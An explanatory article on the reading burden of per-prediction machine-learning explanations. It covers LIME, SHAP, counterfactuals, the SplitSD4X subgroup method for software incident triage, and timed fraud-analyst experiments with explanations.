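# One explanation per prediction: why explaining large numbers of model outputs separately overloads users

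## Local explanations and the work of reading them

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning models. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, software companies to route fault reports, and online platforms to select posts for removal. Most popular explanation methods deal with one output at a time, which suits a person who wants to know why a bank turned her down. They are much less suited to a team with thousands of outputs a day, which would receive thousands of explanations. In *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery*, Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021) called a separate explanation for each prediction overwhelming for the user.

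A black box is a model whose inner workings its users cannot read. It need not be large. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 interacting weights. A post-hoc explanation is one that software computes after the fact, for a model that nobody can read directly. (A short decision tree needs none, since the path of yes-or-no tests leading to an output already explains it.)

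A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input, while a global explanation accounts for its behaviour over all inputs. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call a local explanation an "outcome explanation". Explanations of either kind often rely on a surrogate model, a simple, readable model that imitates the black box near one input or over a region. Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate reproduces what the black box does. Guidotti and colleagues compute it like accuracy but treat the black box's output as the right answer, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity even when the black box is wrong.

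### One loan refusal, explained three ways

Take an applicant who earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has spent two years in her job. The bank's model gives her a 0.42 probability of repaying. The bank lends at 0.50 or above, so it refuses her. (The income comes from an example by Wachter and colleagues; the other figures are illustrative.)

One way to explain the refusal is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The software makes several thousand altered copies of the application, with slightly higher income in some and slightly lower debt in others. It runs each copy through the bank's model and records the score. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the original application, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally,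 it fits a linear model to the scores, so that errors on closer copies count more. The reader sees the coefficients, which might be +0.06 for each extra £10,000 of income, −0.03 for each extra £5,000 of debt, and +0.02 for each further year in the job.

A real credit model may use hundreds of features, so LIME gives coefficients to only a fixed number of them, K, to keep the explanation readable. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded from research on how people explain things to each other that an explanation should contain only the most relevant facts.

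Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead ask how this applicant's score came to differ from the average. Their method, SHAP, produces a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. If the average score is 0.60, SHAP might assign −0.15 to her income, −0.08 to her debt and +0.05 to her time in the job. The average and these numbers must add up to her score, here 0.60 − 0.15 − 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.42.

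To find the number for income, the software brings her facts into the calculation one at a time and notes how far the expected score moves when income arrives. The move depends on the order. If income comes in before debt, the expected score drops by, say, 0.18. If it comes in after debt, the drop is only 0.12, because the debt has already accounted for some of the risk. Three features can arrive in six orders, three of each sort, and the average drop is 0.15. For M features the general formula is

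φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the expected score given only the features in S. Twenty features make more than a million possible sets, so in practice software usually approximates the sum.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Wachter and colleagues' version, the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000. The software looks for a changed application x′ that stays close to the real one, x, but reaches a target score y′. It minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. The distance d is the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. This measure tends to leave most features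 unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. Starting the search from different random points can produce different counterfactuals. For example, the same applicant might also have got the loan by paying off most of her debt.

These are answers to three different questions, and a reader who does not know that can easily misinterpret them. Extending the LIME coefficients in a straight line puts the approval point at an income of about £43,000, but the model approves at £45,000; the gap is the surrogate's error. The attribution of −0.15 does not show how much more she would need to earn. Putting several kinds of explanation on one screen does not reliably help. In the user study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), one participant inferred a ranking of features from a chart that did not support one, then took a second chart's apparent agreement as confirmation. Others ignored whatever conflicted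 with their initial interpretation.

### Why every prediction gets its own explanation

On a chart of income against debt, a line can divide the applicants a model approves from those it refuses. In a complex model that line may bend back on itself many times, but a short enough stretch of it is still nearly straight, and a person can read a straight line. This is the main technical reason local methods spread.

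State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, imitated black boxes with decision trees at most three tests deep, using either a single tree for the whole model or a new tree around each case. On a German credit dataset, the single tree had a fidelity of 0.767, while the local trees averaged 0.952. The local rules were also shorter, with about two conditions each instead of three. Local trees had higher fidelity on four of the five datasets, but on the fifth, Give Me Some Credit, they had 0.874 against the single tree's 0.983.

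Local explanations also had practical advantages. LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so a bank can replace the model and keep the explanation software. Counterfactuals let a company give reasons for a decision without publishing how its system works. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to supply counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

A surrogate built around one applicant approximates the model well only near that applicant, so the next applicant needs another. A model that makes n predictions therefore needs n explanations, and often more. LIME explains each possible class separately when there are more than two, and a single refusal can have several counterfactuals. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports a method that finds thousands of distinct explanations for each image.

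Assuming that similar applicants have similar explanations would no doubt often save a reader time, but it isn't safe. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) describes how near-identical cases can receive conflicting explanations. Sometimes the model's behavior really does change abruptly between the two cases, but sometimes the conflict comes from random sampling in the explanation software, and the reader has no easy way to tell which.

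Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) raise a more radical worry in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, which is that a single explanation may not be informative about the model. They start with all the models the bank might have built, keep those that give this applicant the same score, and then keep only those that would also yield the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if this last step leaves a less complex set of models, in a technical sense from learning theory. For common methods and unrestricted models, it does not reduce the complexity. Counterfactuals fail this test for differentiable functions in general, and SHAP fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth.

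This result concerns what explanations reveal about the model, and the applicant's counterfactual is still true: an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan. The result matters more to someone who hopes to understand the whole system by reading many such explanations. Günther and colleagues also prove that explanations become informative if the model is known to be simple enough, or if each explanation comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. Such a guarantee would also reduce the number of explanations to read, since one could serve every case in the neighbourhood.

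### The reading load

Reading n explanations at t seconds each takes n × t seconds, which should be compared with the staff time available. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 explanations take 60,000 seconds, or about 16.7 hours. An analyst with six free hours a day can read 720 of them. If 2,000 arrive daily, the team needs three analysts to read them full time.

The reader's workload depends on t, the time it takes to understand one explanation, but for a long time researchers did not measure it. Guidotti and colleagues listed the reader's available time as one of the dimensions of interpretability, then noted that none of the work they surveyed included real experiments on how long an explanation takes to understand. Researchers instead used a measure of the explanation's size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules.

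The time needed per explanation could plausibly range from seconds to minutes. In one experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people took 3.6 minutes to go through ten short explanations and mark suspicious words, or about 22 seconds per explanation. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), participants judging warnings about possible security flaws in code made a median of two to three decisions in a 15-minute block. That is five minutes or more per item, though it includes making the decision as well as reading the explanation. Going through 2,000 items would take about 12 hours at 22 seconds each and 167 hours at five minutes each.

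The formula assumes that people read every explanation, but they can skip some. It also treats reading time only as added work. An analyst has to decide on the case anyway, so an explanation that takes 30 seconds to read but saves a minute of investigation reduces the total time. The relevant measure is the difference between the time needed to handle a case with the explanation and without it.

The time it takes to compute explanations is separate from the time it takes to read them, though people sometimes confuse the two. In 2016 LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for one prediction of a large image network. Explaining 2,000 predictions would therefore take less than two hours for the trees and about two weeks for the image network. Two weeks is longer than the 16.7 hours of reading, but a company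 can split the computing among a hundred machines and finish in an afternoon. *PROVEX* (2025), which presents a system for explaining computer-security alerts, proposes adding graphics processors during busy periods, or explaining only the most severe alerts immediately and leaving the others for later. Only the second option reduces the user's reading, at least for a while.

### Who does the reading

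The person affected by a decision reads only her own explanation, so the total number of explanations doesn't overload her. If 2,000 applicants each spend 30 seconds on their own explanations, they spend 16.7 hours in total, but no single person has to spend that long. Wachter and colleagues suggest that she might want the explanation to help her understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time.

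The analyst, who must work through a queue of model outputs and decide on each, does notice the volume. She gets the 2,000 explanations one after another, and time spent on one delays the rest. How much this delay matters depends on the task. Guidotti and colleagues contrast a loan procedure, where there may be time for a long and thorough explanation, with an imminent disaster, where only a simple one is useful.

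Auditors and developers have a third interest, which is how the model behaves across the whole set. They look at single cases mostly to learn about that overall behavior. In *Managing explanations*, a paper on financial regulation, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) assign global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. The law-school network shows why a few local explanations are not enough for an auditor. Its counterfactuals for Black students involved changing their race, while those for white students did not. An auditor who read only the white students' explanations would have seen no sign that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought large-scale statistics were better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

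The first obstacle to giving everyone a single global explanation is fidelity. A single tree that matches a credit model on 76.7% of cases disagrees with it on about 470 of 2,000 applicants, and for each of those applicants the tree's rules explain a decision the bank did not make. A deeper tree would match the model more often, but its rules would be longer, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes.

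A ranking of features by average importance is easier to read but hides more. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) point out in *Summarize with Caution* that an average can obscure behaviour that affects only one group of people, such as older patients, and that inferring something about an individual from it can be a fallacy. They add that some people are owed an explanation of their own case, which no summary of the model provides.

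The remaining option is to write more than one explanation but fewer than 2,000. A bank could, for instance, write one for each subgroup, meaning a set of cases defined by a readable condition on their features, such as "income under £35,000 and less than three years in the job". The usual worry about any reduced set is its coverage, which is the share of predictions that at least one explanation in the set explains within a chosen error. If 30 explanations do this for 1,700 of the 2,000 applicants, coverage is 85%, and the other 300 have no adequate explanation.

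## Incident triage at a software company

Remil and colleagues were thinking of the maintenance desk at Infologic, a French company, when they called separate explanations overwhelming. Three of the five researchers worked there. Infologic's business-management system, Copilote, runs at hundreds of food producers, which use it to track orders, stock and deliveries, so a fault can stop a factory's work. In triage, an on-call engineer looks at each incident first, judges how severe it is, and decides which of 30 services (specialist teams for stock, sales, databases and so on) should fix it.

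Incidents reach the desk in several ways. A customer may phone or file a report, the monitoring system may notice a fault before the customer does, or a predictive model may warn that a disk will soon be full. Remil (2023), in the doctoral thesis *A Data Mining Perspective on Explainable AIOps with Applications to Software Maintenance*, found that tickets frequently moved from team to team or back to an earlier level of support, and that staff often repeated each other's work as a result. (AIOps is the use of machine learning to run and repair IT systems.)

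To automate the choice of service, Remil and colleagues collected 170,000 incident reports, covering seven years and more than 1,000 servers, and trained several models on 65% of them. They turned the text of each report into numbers using tf-idf, which gives a word a high score if it is common in that report and rare in the others. The score is the word's frequency in the report multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of reports and n is the number that contain the word. The models also received inputs such as the time of day and the type of software.

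A neural network did best, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a team's incidents that the model assigns to that team with the share of its assignments to that team that are correct. No other model scored above 0.74. Logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, scored 0.73.

If engineers see the three most likely services instead of one, the network's lead over logistic regression nearly disappears (0.96 against 0.94). A logistic regression over thousands of words is too long to read in full, but its reasons for routing one incident are just the weights of the features present in that incident, so explaining them requires no surrogate model and loses no fidelity. Infologic could perhaps have avoided post-hoc explanations by showing its engineers three suggestions from the simpler model. Remil's thesis cites studies arguing for interpretable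 models over more accurate black boxes in this field. But if the software routes incidents by itself, only the top choice counts, and the network has a large advantage there.

### Explanations that state where they hold

Remil and colleagues wanted explanations because they thought engineers would not trust a model without them, and because they hoped the reasons for choosing a team would also help that team find the cause of the fault. Fitting a local surrogate to each incident would produce more explanations than an engineer could study. It also seemed wasteful, since incidents that share properties may well have similar explanations.

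Other researchers had tried to reduce the number of explanations, either by clustering similar ones or by selecting a few representative ones. Remil and colleagues objected that these methods do not tell the user when each explanation applies. Suppose that in one cluster of explanations, the words "disk" and "swap" push incidents towards the technical team. An engineer with a new incident cannot tell whether it belongs to that cluster without computing its explanation and comparing it with the cluster's. If the shared explanation came with the condition "weekend and no mention of java", she could check the incident against it in a few seconds.

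To find such conditions, they used subgroup discovery, a data-mining technique from the 1990s that searches a dataset for subgroups in which something unusual happens. In the thesis's example, 20% of a set of servers crashed in a given week. A search might find that crashes were much more common among servers that ran version 3 of the sales software and had one type of object taking up more than 2,000 megabytes of memory.

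The search in that example looks for an unusual crash rate, whereas Remil and colleagues' method, SplitSD4X, looks for subgroups in which a single surrogate imitates the black box well. The surrogate serves as the explanation for every incident in the subgroup, and the engineer can identify those incidents by the subgroup's condition.

### Seven incidents, three explanations

Remil and colleagues illustrate the idea with seven made-up incidents and two services, the technical team (TEC) and another labelled OT. In the equations below, each word stands for its tf-idf score in the incident report, and a positive coefficient means the word raises the probability of the chosen service.

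| Incident | Network's choice | Its own surrogate | Condition | Shared surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TEC, 0.9 | disk + 0.1 swap + 0.5 full | Weekend, no mention of java | 0.8 disk + 0.7 swap + 0.4 full |
| 2 | TEC, 0.8 | 0.1 disk + swap + 0.4 full | same | same |
| 3 | TEC, 0.6 | disk − 0.5 http + 0.3 full | same | same |
| 4 | OT, 0.7 | 0.9 java + 0.5 full − 0.2 swap | At least 96% of heap memory in use | java + 0.6 full − 0.3 swap |
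| 5 | OT, 0.8 | java + 0.6 full − 0.3 swap | same | same |
| 6 | OT, 0.8 | 0.8 http | Sales software, not a weekend | 0.9 http |
| 7 | OT, 0.9 | 0.9 http − 0.1 disk | same | same |

Sharing surrogates reduces the seven equations to three. This changes little for incidents 4 to 7, because the equations in each pair were already similar, but the weekend incidents lose more detail. Incident 3 mentions "http", which lowers the technical team's score in that incident's own surrogate. This may be why the network gave the team only 0.6. The shared surrogate omits "http", so it would not explain the low score to an engineer.

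The conditions also overlap. Incident 5 meets two of them because it happened on a weekday, on sales software, with 96% of heap memory in use. An engineer who looked it up under "sales software, not a weekend" would get an explanation based on "http", a word that incident 5 does not contain.

SplitSD4X itself can't produce such an overlap, because it forms subgroups by repeatedly cutting the data in two. Cutting the seven incidents at 96% heap use separates incidents 4 and 5 from the rest. Cutting the rest by whether they happened on a weekend separates 1, 2 and 3 from 6 and 7. The three subgroups are the same as before, but the condition for incidents 6 and 7 is now "less than 96% of heap memory in use and not a weekend", which excludes incident 5.

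### How SplitSD4X finds the subgroups

The user first sets K, the maximum number of explanations she will accept. The software then creates artificial neighbours for every incident, as local methods generally do, and computes the network's 30 probabilities for each neighbour.

SplitSD4X draws the neighbours, which are artificial incidents, from a normal distribution centred on the real incident. Its spread is Σ/z, where Σ describes how the features vary together across the incidents, and dividing by z keeps the neighbours closer to the real incident. Features that usually rise together also tend to do so among the neighbours, which makes them more realistic.

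Remil's thesis justifies this choice by pointing out how sensitive LIME is to its neighbourhood width, σ. In an example the thesis borrows, three different widths give such different surrogates that a reader can't tell whether a feature raises the prediction, lowers it or hardly matters. The normal distribution accounts better for correlations, but the problem remains because someone still has to choose z.

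To explain a subgroup, the software pools the neighbours of all its incidents and fits one linear surrogate to the pool. It uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. Without the penalty, coefficients can swing wildly when many features are strongly correlated, as words in incident reports are. The error of the surrogate w on subgroup s is

L(s, w, b) = Σ_{o∈s} Σ_{o′∈N(o)} Σᵢ ( b(o′)ᵢ − w(o′)ᵢ )²

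Here o is an incident in the subgroup, N(o) contains the incident and its neighbours, and i runs over the services. For each point o′ in N(o), the network gives service i the probability b(o′)ᵢ, which the surrogate estimates as w(o′)ᵢ. For 2,000 incidents with 250 points each and 30 services, the sum has 15 million terms.

All the incidents start as one subgroup with one surrogate. The software tries cutting this subgroup in two at each value of each feature, such as "before or after noon" or "mentions stock or does not". For each cut, it fits a new surrogate to each part and adds the two errors. It keeps the cut with the lowest total. It then finds the best cut within each of the two new subgroups, makes the one that reduces the overall error more, and repeats this until there are K subgroups or no cut reduces the error. The result is a decision tree with a linear equation at the end of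 each branch, and the tests along a branch form the condition for that subgroup.

This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best single step each time without looking ahead, so it can miss a good grouping. Suppose that weekends shift the network's output in one direction for factory software incidents and in the opposite direction for sales software incidents. Neither "weekend" nor "factory" may look useful as a first cut, though the two together would separate the incidents well.

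Finding the best grouping directly is impractical because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Remil and colleagues show this by relating it to weighted set cover, a standard hard problem. In weighted set cover, each set has a weight, and the goal is to choose sets that together include every item and have the lowest total weight. Here the items are incidents, the sets are all the subgroups that some condition can pick out, and each subgroup's weight is its surrogate's error.

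Remil and colleagues also prove that a cut never makes the total error worse. Suppose subgroup s₀, with surrogate w₀, splits into s₁ and s₂. If both halves kept the old surrogate, the total error would stay exactly the same. Refitting can only improve each half, so

L(s₁, w₁, b) + L(s₂, w₂, b) ≤ L(s₁, w₀, b) + L(s₂, w₀, b) = L(s₀, w₀, b)

The argument holds if the fitting step minimises L alone. Remil and colleagues extend it to ridge regression, which minimises L plus a penalty on large coefficients. After a cut, each half has less data than the whole, so the penalty has relatively more weight and may shrink the coefficients enough to raise L slightly. This matters little in practice, because the software rejects any cut that doesn't lower the error.

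The error usually keeps falling as K, the number of explanations, grows, so the user can't choose K from the error alone. She has to decide how much of a gain in fidelity would justify another explanation.

### Twenty-five explanations for 2,000 incidents

For the main experiment, Remil and colleagues drew 2,000 incidents at random from reports that the network had not trained on. They used 250 points per incident and allowed up to 200 subgroups, which took about three hours to compute. They compared SplitSD4X with a single surrogate for all 2,000 incidents and with a separate surrogate for each incident.

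The first few cuts produced most of the improvement over the single surrogate. Remil and colleagues chose 25 subgroups because that was the "elbow" of the error curve, the point after which additional subgroups bring little benefit. They then checked how often each approach picked the same service as the network. The 25 shared surrogates had an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the 2,000 separate ones.

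At 30 seconds per explanation, the reading time falls from 16.7 hours to 12.5 minutes, and the loss of fidelity is small by comparison. But even the separate surrogates did not fully agree with the network. An F1 of 0.87 or 0.88 suggests that in both cases the surrogates predicted a different service from the network for roughly 250 of the 2,000 incidents.

The F1 scores also describe only the incidents to which Remil and colleagues fitted the surrogates. Ideally, engineers could use the conditions to match future incidents to explanations they already know, so that most new incidents would need no new explanation. Testing this would require fixing the 25 subgroups and then measuring fidelity on later incidents. Some of the conditions look as if they might not last. For example, one subgroup consists of incidents that occurred on a Wednesday between 1 a.m. and noon, on supervision servers,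 in reports without the word "stats". It's hard to see why the network would process such incidents differently on a Thursday.

That subgroup nonetheless has one of the more convincing explanations. Its main service is the team for electronic data interchange, the automatic exchange of documents between companies, and the most important word is "daemon", a program that runs in the background. Remil and colleagues knew that daemons perform all of Copilote's data-interchange operations, so the explanation made sense to them. In another subgroup, the word "functionality" made the network more likely to predict the technical team when it appeared in a report's title, but less likely when it appeared in the summary. They took this as a possible defect in the network, which a developer might well have missed among 2,000 separate explanations.

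Remil and colleagues also checked whether the 25 explanations repeated each other by comparing the coefficients of every pair of surrogates. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of coefficients are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The similarity was 0.4 or less in 93% of the 300 pairs, which suggests that merging many more subgroups would have lost real differences.

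The count of 25 somewhat understates how much an engineer has to read, though. Each surrogate estimates a probability for each of the 30 services, so it contains 30 equations. The published examples show only the equation for the subgroup's most common service, which is enough if nearly all the incidents go there. In the subgroup of reports that mention "stock" but not "stats", only about 41% belong to the stock team. The stock team's equation is of little use for explaining the other 59%, so the engineer would have to read the surrogate's other equations as well.

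With one equation per service in each of the 25 subgroups, a user would have 750 equations to read, which would take more than six hours at 30 seconds each. The real number is probably much smaller, since few subgroups will contain incidents for all 30 services, but it is certainly more than 25. Remil's thesis proposes favouring subgroups whose incidents mostly go to a single service. This would reduce the number of equations per subgroup, but it would probably also require more subgroups or a larger error, because the software could no longer choose cuts for fidelity alone.

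### How many explanations the engineers would have to read

The 170,000 reports span seven years, which averages only about 67 a day. Reading all the explanations for one day would take 34 minutes at 30 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take less than six hours, which the on-call engineers could divide among themselves. The experiment's 2,000 incidents equal about a month of reports.

A seven-year average understates the recent load, because the company was growing by more than 10% a year. If reports had grown at 10% a year, there would have been about 87 a day in the final year, which is still manageable.

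Reading the explanations would also take little time compared with the rest of the work. In a talk with the same title as the thesis, Remil (2024) reported that Infologic's maintenance work at the end of 2019 took about 5,600 days, equivalent to 28 full-time employees. This appears to be an annual figure, since it works out to 200 days per employee. Reading an explanation for each of some 24,000 reports a year would take about 200 hours, or 29 seven-hour days, which is around 0.5% of the total. A team could recover that time if the explanations prevented even a modest number of misrouted tickets.

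Remil and colleagues' argument therefore depends on incidents that machines report. Infologic could generate many of them. In *On-Premise AIOps Infrastructure for a Software Editor SME*, Bendimerad, Mathonat and colleagues (2023) describe how the company monitors its servers. Software on each machine records measurements, some every ten seconds, and an alert engine compares them with thresholds or with the output of machine-learning models. Staff can set the engine to open incident tickets automatically. The company has more than 1,000 servers, so two automatic tickets per server per day would be enough to produce 2,000 incidents daily. In the thesis, Remil also lists "alert flooding" among the company's existing problems and warns that it can lead staff to overlook critical alerts.

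Many automatic tickets may not need the triage model. According to the thesis, when the monitoring system finds an anomaly in an Oracle database, it opens a ticket and sends it directly to the database team. The rule that detects the fault also determines which team receives the ticket, so there is no prediction to explain. The model is more useful for alerts without an obvious owner, such as an unusual combination of measurements across several components. A count of such alerts would make the case for overload much stronger.

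Many tickets are also near-duplicates, because one fault can affect several customers or trigger several alarms. Another chapter of the thesis presents a fast method for finding near-duplicate crash reports. If Infologic merged such reports before triage, the network would make fewer predictions and engineers would have fewer explanations to read, with no loss of fidelity.

The number of explanations per reader also depends on who wants them. In the thesis, some of the requests come from service teams that want to know why they received a particular incident. With 67 reports a day and 30 services, a team receives just over two a day on average. The busiest teams receive far more, but most could easily read a separate explanation for each incident. For them a shared explanation may be worse, since it can leave out the detail that made their incident unusual, as "http" did in the toy example.

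A summary is more useful to an engineer who maintains the network, since she may well examine a month of decisions at once. She would look for findings like the one about "functionality".

### Whether the summaries helped anyone

One research question in the 2021 experiment was whether the shared explanations "help practitioners understand the black box results". Remil and colleagues answered it by interpreting four subgroups themselves. No on-call engineer used the summaries, and nobody measured whether the summaries helped engineers route incidents faster, make fewer mistakes or predict what the network would do.

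The F1 score of 0.87 shows that the surrogates choose nearly the same services as the network, which is necessary for accurate explanations, but it can't replace such a test. An engineer might still misread the coefficients, forget the conditions, or decide that looking up the right subgroup takes more effort than reading the ticket.

In *How Can Subgroup Discovery Help AIOps?*, a short paper on the doctoral project, Remil (2021) wrote that the explanations helped practitioners understand why an incident had gone to a given team, but the published experiments do not establish this. Remil also acknowledged that getting people to adopt subgroup discovery in practice is difficult, and had concluded from work with Infologic's data that users needed visual tools and ways to add their own knowledge and feedback, in addition to good search methods.

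Two years later the thesis presented the method again as SplitSD-4XAI, with the same results and still no user study. Infologic was by then deploying the triage model, but explanations for the service teams were still a goal. The thesis also suggested replacing the LIME-style surrogates with SHAP and using the subgroups to compare different models. The group's other publications from this period mostly concern other maintenance problems, such as slow database queries, memory errors and duplicate crash reports. *AIOps Solutions for Incident Management* (Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider field.

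## Payment fraud review and the time explanations take

Researchers in payment fraud have timed professionals working through real cases with and without explanations, which nobody did at Infologic. The same three fraud analysts took part in two experiments. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first, described in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran the second, described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), and published a revised account in 2024. Both experiments used payments from the autumn of 2019, so they reflect an older generation of fraud and software, but they are still among the most direct measurements of how much time explanations take in a review queue.

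### Which payments reach a person

The payments came from a large online retailer. Its model, a random forest (which combines the outputs of many decision trees), gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments that score below 500, which make up 82.1% of the total, and declines those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts review the uncertain payments in between. The retailer's own rules also send them some payments from outside this range, which make up 6.2% of the dataset.

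The dataset contains 231,362 payments over 56 days, or about 4,100 a day. If these were all the retailer's payments, the analysts had about 610 a day to review, or 860 if the rule-flagged payments were additional. Each of the three analysts would then have had 200 to 290 a day.

The queue therefore removes about four in five explanations without clustering or summarising, and with no loss of fidelity for the cases that remain. But nobody looks at why the model approved the other payments, including any frauds that scored below 500. The band also holds the payments on which the model is least certain, so analysts mostly read explanations where the score is least informative.

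### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues ran the experiment in stages on 1,300 payments from the review band. At first the analysts saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last purchase. Then they saw the risk score as well. In the last stage they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method that divides a score among the features by following the payment's path through each tree. All the explanations used the same format, listing the six most influential features in plain words, with red for those that raised suspicion and green for those that lowered it.

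| What the analysts saw | Payments | Mean time | Correct decisions | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 200 | 59.5 s | 62.0% | 35.9% |
| Details and score | 200 | 44.6 s | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 50.3 s | 58.6% | 27.0% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 43.0 s | 56.5% | 25.6% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 45.7 s | 59.7% | 31.1% |

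Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations significantly speed up decisions, which is true in comparison with showing the payment details alone. Everyone who saw an explanation also saw the score, which by itself cut the time by 15 seconds. Compared with the score alone, LIME added 5.7 seconds, SHAP added 1.1 and TreeInterpreter saved 1.6, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

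An accuracy of 51% is about what a coin toss would achieve. The researchers selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the real queue, but the analysts seem to have kept working as if most payments were honest. The shares in the table, together with the rate at which the analysts blocked legitimate payments, imply that they approved roughly three-quarters or more of the payments in every condition, and so missed a great deal of fraud.

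With explanations, the analysts regained some of the accuracy they had lost when they first saw the score, but this gain was not significant either, even at the lenient threshold Jesus and colleagues used (p < 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05).

The three methods also gave the analysts quite different reasons for the same payment. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their features, or between one and two of the six. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster.

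### The second experiment and its measure of losses

Amarasinghe and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, used the same retailer, model, analysts and explanation methods. They thought the artificial fraud rate and the use of plain accuracy had made the earlier results hard to apply to the real queue. Each condition therefore had 500 new payments with the real fraud rate of 15%. The analysts could also escalate a payment, as they can at work, to a senior colleague who would research it further or contact the customer.

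To judge decisions, Amarasinghe and colleagues used percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, the formula is

regret = ( 0.8 × value of legitimate payments blocked + 3 × value of fraudulent payments approved ) / ( 4 × value of all legitimate payments )

The 4 stands for the sale itself plus future purchases worth three times as much. Blocking a legitimate payment costs 0.8 of its value, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, because the retailer has to refund the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

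Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. She blocks 10 legitimate payments, which loses the retailer $800, and misses 8 frauds, which loses it $2,400. She is right 82% of the time, and the total loss is $3,200 out of a possible $34,000, a regret of 9.4%. Approving everything would have raised her accuracy to 85% but also raised the regret to 13.2%. Judged by accuracy alone, she would do better not to review the payments at all. The analysts' actual accuracy was between 77% and 83% in every condition, lower than if they had approved everything.

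The score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, mostly because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments. They caught about the same share of the fraud as before, 49%, and regret fell only slightly, from 9.5% to 8.9%. With explanations, regret was 9.7% for TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree models), 10.0% for TreeInterpreter and 11.6% for LIME. None of these differed significantly from regret with the score alone.

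The experiment was too small to rule out a real harm or benefit from explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and a few expensive ones can change the regret considerably. Analysts caught 38% to 41% of the fraud with explanations and 49% with the score alone, a difference of about seven or eight payments that could easily be due to chance.

### Taking out the escalation penalty

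The reported mean times are 51.3 seconds with the score, 67.3 with SHAP, 65.6 with TreeInterpreter and 57.7 with LIME. On these figures, SHAP added 16 seconds per payment. But besides the analysts' own time, the means include 600 seconds for each escalated payment, which Amarasinghe and colleagues added to represent the senior colleague's work. Escalations were rare, but at ten minutes each they have a large effect on the average.

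The penalty can be subtracted using the escalation rates. With SHAP, the analysts escalated 3.2% of payments, so their own mean time was about 67.3 − 600 × 0.032 = 48.1 seconds. The table lists this time for every condition, along with how many payments one analyst could decide in six hours at that speed. The last two rows are placebos, which the next part describes.

| What the analysts saw | Reported mean | Escalated | Mean without penalty | Decisions in six hours |
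|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 43.8 s | 493 |
| Details and score | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 38.1 s | 567 |
| With SHAP | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 48.1 s | 449 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 48.8 s | 443 |
| With LIME | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 42.1 s | 513 |
| With random features | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 49.1 s | 440 |
| With irrelevant features | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 52.6 s | 411 |

When the time attributed to escalations is excluded, SHAP adds 10 seconds instead of 16, TreeInterpreter about 11 instead of 14, and LIME 4 instead of 6. The other 6 seconds for SHAP come from about five extra escalations in 500 payments, a difference that was not significant. The score saves less than 6 seconds instead of 28, because most of the reported saving came from analysts escalating fewer payments.

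Escalations take up the company's time, so the penalty should count toward the total time spent on reviews, but not toward an estimate of how long people take over an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues found the slowdowns significant for SHAP (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03), but they tested the times with the penalty included. The smaller differences that remain without it need their own test. These might well be significant too, since a few 600-second penalties add a lot of random variation to an average.

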